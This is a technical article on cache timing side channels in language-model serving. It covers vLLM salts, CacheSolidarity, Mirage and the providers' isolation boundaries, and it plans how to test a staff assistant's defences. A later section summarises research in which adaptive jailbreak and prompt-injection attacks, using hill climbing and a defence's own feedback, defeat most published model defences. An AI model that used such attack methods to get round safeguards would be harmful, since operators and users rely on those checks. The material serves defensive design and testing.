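A server can separate customers' prefix caches by requiring the customer's identity to match as well as the text. In vLLM, the operator can attach a value called a salt to each request, and only requests with the same salt share cached text. According to *CacheSolidarity*, vLLM added salts after a vulnerability report in 2025, but using them remains optional.

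An application can get the same effect without support from the server by starting each user's prompt with a different identifier. A prefix match has to begin with the first token, so this prevents any match between users. CacheSolidarity uses this method for the fully separated system in its comparison. The application has to add the identifier itself, and if users can also send prompts directly to the server, the identifier should be impossible to guess.

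With fully separate caches, users still benefit from their own earlier requests, but not from other users' requests. *CacheSolidarity* cites earlier measurements in which 9 to 60 percent of requests shared an opening with another request from the same user, and up to 30 percent shared one with a request from a different user.

The slowdown from separate caches depends on the workload and on how busy the server is. Yan and Zhang measured it with 64 customers whose prompts all began with the same sensitive text. At 8 requests a second, the typical wait for the first token was 86 milliseconds with a shared cache and 88 with separate ones. At 16 requests a second, close to the server's capacity, the wait was 542 milliseconds with a shared cache and 1,858 with separate ones, because the server had to process the same opening again for each customer. Separating caches may therefore add little delay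 when the server has spare capacity.

### Where the providers draw the boundary

The large providers keep different customers' caches separate, but some users within the same customer's organization can share one. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* says members of the same organization can share a cache. Anthropic's older documentation, *Prompt Caching (beta)*, also describes isolation by organization. *CacheSolidarity* reports that Anthropic has since narrowed the boundary to the workspace, a subdivision of an organization's account. It also gives the boundaries for the other services in the table.

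| Service | Who can share cached text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organization |
| Anthropic | One workspace |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account |
| Google Vertex AI | One project |
| vLLM on the operator's own server | Everyone, unless the operator adds salts |

The same model's caches can be separated differently depending on where a customer buys access. Anthropic says the cache sits in whichever infrastructure serves the model. According to Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a third-party summary, Claude's caches are separated by workspace on Anthropic's own API but only by organization on Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI.

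All these boundaries separate one paying account from another. A software company that serves 200 client firms through one OpenAI organization therefore has to separate the firms itself, using the provider's cache keys or an identifier at the start of each prompt.

### Separating only what looks sensitive

Selective separation tries to protect private text while letting customers share the rest. SafeKV checks each prompt with fixed rules, then with a small language model and, if necessary, with the main model. It shares only text classified as harmless. *CacheSolidarity* rebuilt this earlier system and found that it missed private details in about 3 percent of prompts. Some of these details were only implied, as in "I pick up insulin weekly".

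CacheSolidarity looks at who reuses a text instead of what the text says. It assumes an attacker who is an ordinary user, possibly with several accounts, and who can tell from the response time which parts of a request were in the cache. The server stores a prompt as a chain of entries, each covering 16 tokens in the tests, and records who created each entry. Suppose users at three firms share a writing assistant:

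1. A manager at the first firm requests a letter about closing the Leeds office, using a common template. The server creates entries for the template and for the part that names Leeds, and records the manager as their owner.
2. A user at the second firm sends the same template with "York". The server reuses the template, flags its last entry because two users have now shared it, and creates a new entry for York.
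3. A user at the third firm guesses "Leeds". The server reuses the template but stops at the flag, because the next entry belongs to the manager. It processes "Leeds" again, which takes as long as a miss.
4. The manager repeats the original request and gets the full speed, because the entries after the flag are the manager's own.

A wrong guess therefore protects the secret from every later guess, even if the attacker switches accounts. But the entry had no flag before step 2, so if the user had guessed "Leeds" in that step, the fast reply would have confirmed the guess.

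*CacheSolidarity* proves that an attacker learns nothing about other users' entries unless the attacker's first guess is correct, as in the example, or the secret is in the first entry, which has no earlier entry for the server to flag. To estimate how often these cases occur, the researchers hid private details in four public collections of prompts and let a language model guess them. The first guess was right for 1.5 to 5.0 percent of prompts, and 0.01 to 1.35 percent had a secret in the first entry. Overall, the system protected about 96 percent of prompts.

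These figures apply to an attacker who has to guess. Under CacheSolidarity, someone who has a copy of a document can still test whether another customer submitted it, unless a third customer has already shared the same text.

The checks add 0.007 milliseconds to a request and 32 bytes to each cache entry. Compared with a separate cache for each user, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70 percent more cached text and reduced response time by up to 30 percent. On average, it stayed within 5 to 10 percent of an unprotected shared cache. In a workload where users shared no text, it had no advantage over separate caches.

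CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when the server is so busy that hits and misses take similar times. The operator sets how much the two distributions of response times must overlap before this happens. In a ten-minute test with a 13-billion-parameter model, attacks failed when this threshold was about 60 percent or higher. For medical or legal applications, the researchers recommend 80 to 100 percent, where 100 percent keeps the protection always on. They say only full separation is reliable if an operator needs absolute security.

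### How Mirage counts guesses

Mirage leaves the cache shared and delays answers when a user appears to be guessing. Yan and Zhang assume an attacker who knows the opening of somebody's prompt and tries to find out what follows. The attacker can open several accounts, send many requests at once, flush the cache and measure when each token arrives, but has no access to the server itself. Mirage then works as follows:

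1. The operator gives each prompt opening a sensitivity weight w between 0 and 1. A whole service can have the weight 1, so nobody has to recognize secrets in the text.
2. For each user and each sensitive opening, Mirage keeps a score. A continuation that it has not seen before adds w to the score. Exact repeats add nothing in the standard setting.
3. The score shrinks by 0.5 percent every second. If t seconds have passed since the last request, the new score is 0.995ᵗ × S + w for a new continuation, up to a fixed maximum.
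4. While the score is at most 1, answers go out at their natural speed. Above 1, Mirage holds every answer for that opening until a time that almost all misses would meet.
5. If several delayed answers for the same opening are waiting, Mirage releases them in random order. Some servers process the request with the longest cached match first, so the order could otherwise reveal which guess was right.

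With a weight of 1, the first continuation raises the score to exactly 1, and a second soon afterwards raises it to almost 2, which triggers the delays. Registered users have separate scores, so 50 doctors asking different questions about one patient record do not trigger delays for one another. Anonymous users share a single score, so an attacker cannot get a new allowance by opening another connection.

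The scores are in ordinary memory, not in the cache, so flushing the cache does not reset them. Tracking 10,000 sensitive openings takes about 35 MB, and each decision takes about 6 microseconds.

The delays are long but affect few honest users. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the typical wait for a first request about a sensitive text was 150 milliseconds, almost the same as without a defence. During an attack it rose to 418 milliseconds. Padding every sensitive request would have made all users wait about 417 milliseconds.

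The following table shows how often three published attacks succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Attack | No defence | Mirage | Separate caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird, which recovers one token from response times | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| InputSnatch, which recovers a name and an illness | 59.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| OptiLeak, which uses the order of the answers | 68.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

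The delayed answers still leak a little information. Yan and Zhang trained a classifier to tell hits from misses using 20 measurements of each guess. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 on their smallest model, compared with 0.96 without a defence. They estimate that the attacker would need about 17 delayed requests for each bit of information. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used the gaps between tokens reached 0.63, so the larger model seems to leak more. They did not test any larger models.

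A version of Mirage for semantic caches counts how many different subjects a user asks about and adds delays once the user has asked about several. In a test with 40 medical topics and simulated response times, an attacker trying to tell whether somebody had asked about a topic was right 99 percent of the time without the defence and about half the time with it, which is no better than guessing. But an attacker who only wants to know whether Alice asked about heart disease might never ask about enough subjects to trigger the delays.

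### An attacker who waits between guesses

Because Mirage's scores shrink, an attacker could send one guess, wait for the score to fall, and then send the next. In the worst case that Yan and Zhang measured, this attacker found the right candidate 76.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for random guessing. Counting exact repeats towards the score reduced the rate to 25.5 percent.

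Yan and Zhang consider the 76.5 percent unrealistic because it depends on three assumptions. They reset the attacker's score to zero before every guess, which in practice would take many minutes of waiting. They also kept the victim's text in the cache throughout, and they stopped the attacker's wrong guesses from entering the cache and producing misleading hits. They argue that the first two assumptions contradict each other, since other customers' requests would push the victim's text out of the cache while the attacker waits. In a more realistic test with eight candidates and no resets, the attacker was right 12.0 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing.

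Whether the victim's text disappears depends on how long the attack takes. A guessing rate of 0.51 percent corresponds to about 196 candidates. A score takes 138 seconds to halve and about 15 minutes to fall to one percent of its value. Trying all 196 therefore takes about seven and a half hours with a 138-second wait for each, or about two days with a 15-minute wait.

Some caches keep text that long. A contributor to the forum thread *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently* reports that OpenAI now keeps cached prompts for 24 hours by default. OpenAI's customers have separate caches, so this attack would not work between them. A shared cache that kept prompts for the same period would give an attacker enough time. An attacker with 20 accounts would have 20 separate scores and could finish in about 23 minutes with the shorter wait or two and a half hours with the longer one.

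The third assumption is harder for an attacker to meet. The worst-case attack measured every candidate five times, and after the first measurement the attacker's own request is normally in the cache. The true risk is therefore probably well below 76.5 percent, but an operator with a long-lived cache should not rely on the victim's text disappearing from it. Mirage's stricter setting delays even the first request, so the attacker no longer gets any guesses without a delay. Honest users then wait as long as they would for a cache miss, but the operator still saves the computing costs.

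### Attackers on the same side of the boundary

A boundary between companies does not protect the Leeds memo from the company's own employees, because the manager and the employee use the same index and may share a cache. For the staff assistant, the boundary has to follow each document's permissions. The search should check those permissions before it scores anything, and the keyword statistics should come from public documents or those the employee may open.

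Caches need to be separated too. If the manager asks which office is closing and a semantic cache stores the answer, an employee who asks a similar question could receive that answer without having to measure response times. The operator can avoid this by letting two people share stored answers only if they are allowed to open the same documents. In a company where almost everyone has slightly different permissions, few people would share a cache, so a separate cache for each user would be simpler.

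Permissions also change. If the manager moves to another department and loses access to the memo, the system has to delete answers based on it from the manager's cache as well.

Separation is impossible when a service exists to compare a user's input with somebody else's data. For example, a plagiarism checker with a separate index for each university could not find essays copied from another university. Face logins and content filters have the same problem. The operator can keep unrelated data out of the comparison, for example by checking a face only against the account the person claims to own. The result still depends on the secret, so the operator has to limit how much each answer reveals and how many answers anyone can collect.

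## Choosing and testing a combination of defences

Suppose the company decides to fix its staff assistant. The assistant compares 768-dimensional embeddings, shows a relevance score beside every result, searches one index for six departments, and reuses answers from a semantic cache shared by all employees. The operator must choose several defences and test them together, because one overlooked output can make the others ineffective.

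### What every output depends on

The operator starts by listing what must stay secret. The list includes the text of every restricted document and, for documents such as the Leeds memo, their subject and existence. It also includes employees' questions, since a manager's question about redundancy terms can itself reveal sensitive information.

Next, the operator lists the people who can query the assistant. Every employee and contractor has an account, can type anything, can add documents to the index, and can share results with colleagues. Support staff can also open the log viewer. The operator then writes down which secrets can affect each output.

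| Output | Secrets it depends on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and order of results | Restricted documents in the shared index | Check permissions before scoring |
| Blanked-out results | Restricted documents | Replace with a yes-or-no notice, for some documents only |
| Relevance scores | Restricted documents | Remove |
| Written answer | Retrieved passages and colleagues' cached questions | Use only permitted passages and the user's own cache |
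| Response time | Colleagues' cached questions | Give each user a separate cache |
| Debug, cache and usage fields | Scores and cache hits | Remove on the server |
| Log viewer | Everyone's questions and scores | Restrict access |

### Choosing the defences in order

The operator first removes every dependence on restricted documents that the assistant can do without. The search checks permissions before it computes any score, so the Leeds memo does not affect a search by someone who isn't allowed to open it. If the assistant also uses keyword search, it takes its word statistics from public documents.

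Separate caches save less time than the shared cache, which cut the average wait from 2.74 to 1.98 seconds in the earlier example with invented times. But the company doesn't need to delay any answers, because employees can learn only about their own earlier questions from a fast reply.

After these changes, the remaining scores are for documents that the employee can read anyway. The operator still removes them, because nobody in the company uses them and a future mistake in the permission check would otherwise expose exact scores again.

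The company wants to keep one link between departments, so that an analyst who is about to write a market report finds out if another department already has one. When a restricted document scores above 0.8, the assistant shows the notice "a restricted document matches your question". Each department decides which of its documents can trigger the notice, and the personnel department excludes the Leeds memo.

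No practical query limit would have protected the memo's subject. If the company has 30 offices, an employee could ask about each office's closure in turn and see which question triggers the notice. In theory, five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one office out of 30 (2⁵ = 32).

The notice for the market report reveals the subject on purpose, and only the contents are secret. The operator allows 100 answers per document to people who can't open it, counted across all accounts and including near misses. Fully reconstructing the report's vector with 20 halvings per equation would take 15,360 answers after the first "yes". When the limit is reached, the operator turns off the notice for that document until its owner has looked at the queries.

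### How defences interact

Hiding a score on the page is not enough if the search service returns it elsewhere. Microsoft's *Relevance scoring in hybrid search using Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF)* describes how Azure AI Search combines keyword and vector results. Each document gets 1/(rank + k) from each list, with k around 60, so one that comes first in both lists scores 2/61, or about 0.033. This combined score depends only on ranks, but a caller who adds a debug parameter to the query also gets the separate scores, which include the vector similarity according to Microsoft's *QueryResultDocumentSubscores interface*. If the assistant forwards whatever parameters the browser sends, an employee can get these scores by adding the debug parameter.

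Gateway software between an application and its language model can reveal cache hits in the same way. When Bifrost's gateway reuses an answer for a similar question, it returns the exact cosine similarity in the response headers and usually in the body, according to Bifrost's *Semantic Caching*, which gives an example of 0.95. The gateway's log viewer also shows the similarity. NeuralTrust documents similar headers for its own gateway, and LiteLLM's *Caching* describes a header that comes with cached answers. As with model providers' usage fields, if the assistant passes these headers on, delaying responses won't hide cache hits.

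Two request headers in Bifrost would also help an attacker. One lets the caller raise the similarity threshold for a single request. Even if the assistant hid the similarity, an employee could work it out by repeating a question with different thresholds, just as a caller could in a search that accepts a cut-off. The other header stops the gateway from storing the answer. An attacker's probe normally enters the cache and spoils later measurements, but this header lets the attacker repeat a probe as often as they like.

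By default, the gateway reuses an answer only for the same access key and user. If the assistant sends everyone's requests with one key and no user attached, the gateway treats all employees as the same user. The assistant has to attach the employee's identity on the server, build each request itself, and return only approved fields.

Noise and rounding interact in a less obvious way. Noise here means a random amount that the system adds to a score. With enough noise, the system can offer differential privacy, a guarantee that its outputs change little when one record changes. If s and s′ are two versions of the data that differ in one record, then for every set A of possible values,

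P(noisy score in A | s) ≤ e^ε × P(noisy score in A | s′) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Rounding the noisy score to one decimal does not weaken this protection, because a displayed 0.8 means only that the noisy score was between 0.75 and 0.85, and the inequality already covers that set of values. Any later calculation that doesn't use the secret again also leaves the protection intact.

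Rounding scores before adding noise can make the noise ineffective. Scores of 0.849 and 0.851 round to 0.8 and 0.9, so the noise has to mask a difference of 0.1 instead of 0.002. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, a displayed score of 0.812 almost certainly came from a rounded score of 0.8.

Adding a little noise before rounding can make a system weaker than rounding alone. Suppose the true score is 0.812 and the system displays one decimal place. Without noise, an attacker who repeats the same probe always sees 0.8. If the system adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 each time, the displayed scores are mostly 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, with an occasional 0.6 or 1.0, and they average very close to 0.812. After 400 repeats, the attacker knows the score to within about 0.006. To prevent this, the system can reuse the same noise whenever it receives the same probe, although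 an attacker can still average over slightly different wordings.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before anyone runs an attack, the operator writes down which results would lead them to reject the design. Otherwise they could explain away any result, and the test would be of little use.

| Test | Result that rejects the design |
|---|---|
| Replace the Leeds memo and repeat the same queries | Outputs differ by more than they do between two runs with the same memo |
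| Reconstruct documents that can trigger the notice, with the limit switched off | Any confidential name or figure appears within 500 answers, five times the limit |
| Infer which documents outside the notice are in the index | The attack finds more than 1% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
| Time one employee's questions after another employee has asked them | Replies are faster than for new questions |

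The numbers are choices for this company, and the second test includes a fivefold margin for better attacks.

### Replacing the secret

The most direct way to test whether a channel is closed is to change the secret and see whether anything else changes. The operator makes three copies of the whole system. One contains the Leeds memo, one has a memo of the same length about York instead, and one has no memo. A program logs in as an employee who is not allowed to open the memo and sends the same few thousand queries to each copy, including many about office closures.

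The program records everything that reaches the employee's computer, including headers, error messages, the order of results and the time of each reply. Language models can phrase the same answer differently from run to run, so the operator also compares two runs on the copy with the Leeds memo to see how much the outputs vary by chance.

Running the same queries on the old, leaky assistant shows whether the test can detect a leak. If the test finds no difference there, either the queries aren't similar enough to the memo or the program isn't recording the right outputs.

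If the outputs on the repaired copies do not change, the channel is closed for the queries tested. Another query might still reveal something, so the operator should also confirm in the code that the permission check comes before every use of the document. The outputs will differ for the market report because the notice depends on it by design, so that document needs the reconstruction test.

### Timing hits and misses under load

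Gu and colleagues tested for shared prompt caches in a similar way. One user sent a long prompt of random letters, then another user sent a prompt with the same beginning. The second user also sent entirely new prompts for comparison. Without a shared cache, both groups of replies should take equally long. The researchers collected 250 response times for each group in random order and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two groups in the share of replies that have arrived by any given moment.

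They counted a difference only if it had less than a one-in-100-million probability of arising by chance. That strict threshold makes sense before telling a company that its service leaks, but it is a poor standard for declaring one's own system safe. With 250 timings per group, the largest gap must be at least 27 percentage points to count, so smaller leaks go unnoticed. With 5,000 timings per group and a one-in-1,000 threshold, a gap of about 4 points is enough.

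The operator should also test with pairs of employees, both in the same department and in different departments. To find out who shared a cache, Gu and colleagues tested two users in the same organization and then two in different organizations. A test with only one account would wrongly reject the staff assistant's new design, because employees still get fast replies to their own repeated questions. It would also miss an attack that several employees carry out together.

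A test may miss a cache if the victim sends each prompt only once. One request was enough for most of the services where the researchers found caching, but they detected it in OpenAI's and Azure's embedding models only when the victim sent each prompt 25 times. They suspect that these services spread requests over several servers with separate caches. A test that used only short questions could also miss a cache that leaks long documents, because hits on short prompts are harder to recognize.

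Random letters work as test prompts for a prefix cache, but a semantic cache might treat many such strings as similar. For the staff assistant, one employee should ask ordinary questions on unrelated subjects and another should rephrase them. The operator runs the test at both quiet and busy times, with recorded traffic from real users, because heavy load can hide a timing difference that is clear when the system is quiet.

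### Adapting the attack to the defence

The reconstruction test depends most on the attacker's skill. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which persuade a language model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model reads. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

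Against two defences that reworded the model's instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adapted attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The adapted attack was essentially hill climbing. A language model repeatedly proposed changes to the attack text, the researchers ran the new versions, and the program continued with the best ones. When the researchers tested filters that detect malicious text, they gave the attack the filter's confidence score after each attempt. It succeeded over 90 percent of the time against three filters and 71 percent against a fourth. They did not run the same attack without the scores, so these results don't show how much the scores helped.

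Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it still takes the same actions. The attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without using information about MELON, and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked. The company should therefore give its testers the full design, including the limit of 100 answers and the list of removed fields. It should also invite people to attack the system by hand. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants in a public competition together succeeded on every task.

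Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so their results don't translate directly into query limits. An attack that needs thousands of attempts may be impractical against an assistant that gives at most 100 answers per document.

Other recent work includes adapted attacks in a standard test procedure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) starts with an existing attack and, when simpler attempts fail, has a language model revise it for ten rounds to target the defence. One tested defence, which rewrites incoming text to remove hidden instructions, showed a notable failure rate only in that last stage. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also allows up to ten rounds and lets the attacker see the defence's explanations or the agent's responses. It describes earlier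 adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. Starting with simple attacks saves effort, but the operator should not stop testing just because those attacks fail.

To see what a query limit achieves, the testers switch it off and plot how much they have recovered after 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 answers. They should plot several attacks and base the limit on the fastest, because testing only one can be misleading. In the attacks on faces by Rahimi and colleagues, someone who tried only hill climbing might have considered a limit of 500 queries safe, although better probes needed only about 50.

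For the market report, the testers can type sentences, which makes a full reconstruction harder than it was for faces. They would use the notice to find wordings close to the threshold, have a language model propose more specific ones, and combine answers from several accounts. They should also try to keep their questions from being counted, for example by asking ones that score just below the near-miss range.

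The choice of attack and the way testers measure success can also change how strong a defence appears. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, reconstructed faces from image classifiers trained on private photos. Changing the attack's objective and taking larger steps increased the share of faces recovered by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 on one photo collection. The largest increase, from 10.5 to 69.2 percent, was for a defence that had seemed strong. For another model, measured success rose from 43.0 to 90.1 percent when the researchers used a different program to judge whether the same reconstructed images showed the right person.

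The attackers in these experiments had full access to the model, so the percentages don't apply to the staff assistant. Its testers still face the same measurement problem, because a reconstruction of the market report might share few words with the original yet contain the one confidential sales figure. They should therefore count recovered facts as well as matching words, and have a person read a sample of the reconstructions.

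### Finding the most exposed documents

A system can score well on average while protecting one document badly. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd defence that protects every record except one, whose presence or absence it reveals. The usual tests would rate this defence as almost perfectly private on a collection of 50,000 records, and adding more records that it protects would improve the rating further.

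The effect also occurs in ordinary systems. Aerni and colleagues tested membership inference on image classifiers, where an attacker tries to find out which pictures a model was trained on. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attack identified about 4 percent of the training pictures, but it succeeded 99.9 percent of the time for the most exposed picture. The most exposed pictures were unusual or wrongly labelled, such as one of a boat on land.

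Measuring one picture this precisely took 20,000 trained models. The researchers then needed only 64 models by using 500 test records, called canaries, designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones. They added each canary at random to the training data of half the models and reported the attack's success on the canaries alone. Using the 500 most exposed real pictures would have given a success rate of 63 percent, because only a few of those came close to the worst case.

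In a company's index, the most exposed documents are probably those whose facts appear nowhere else. To test the defences on such documents, the operator can write 500 restricted memos with invented project names and figures, put a random half of them in the index, and let testers guess which ones it contains. Repeating this 40 times, with a new random half each time, gives 20,000 guesses, about 10,000 of them for absent memos. A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would then mean about ten absent memos wrongly guessed to be present, which is enough for a rough measurement. With only 500 guesses for absent memos, a single such error would give a rate of 0.2 percent.

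The memos should cover different subjects. If all 500 were about office closures, they would displace one another in the search results, and each would be less exposed than the real Leeds memo. Aerni and colleagues give a similar warning about using many pictures of boats on land.

If the permission check works, the testers can only guess. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, they should find about 0.1 percent of the memos that are present, or ten in 10,000. The design allows them to find up to 1 percent, to leave room for chance. If they find more, some output still depends on the memos, and the operator can add the outputs back one at a time to identify which one.

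The operator should automatically repeat the replacement test after every software update, since a new version of the gateway or search service may add a field that nobody reviewed. Bifrost's documentation is inconsistent about one such field. It lists the similarity score only for cache hits, but its troubleshooting steps include reading the score after a miss. If the installed version does return scores on misses, an employee could use them to approach a colleague's question step by step, so the operator has to check.
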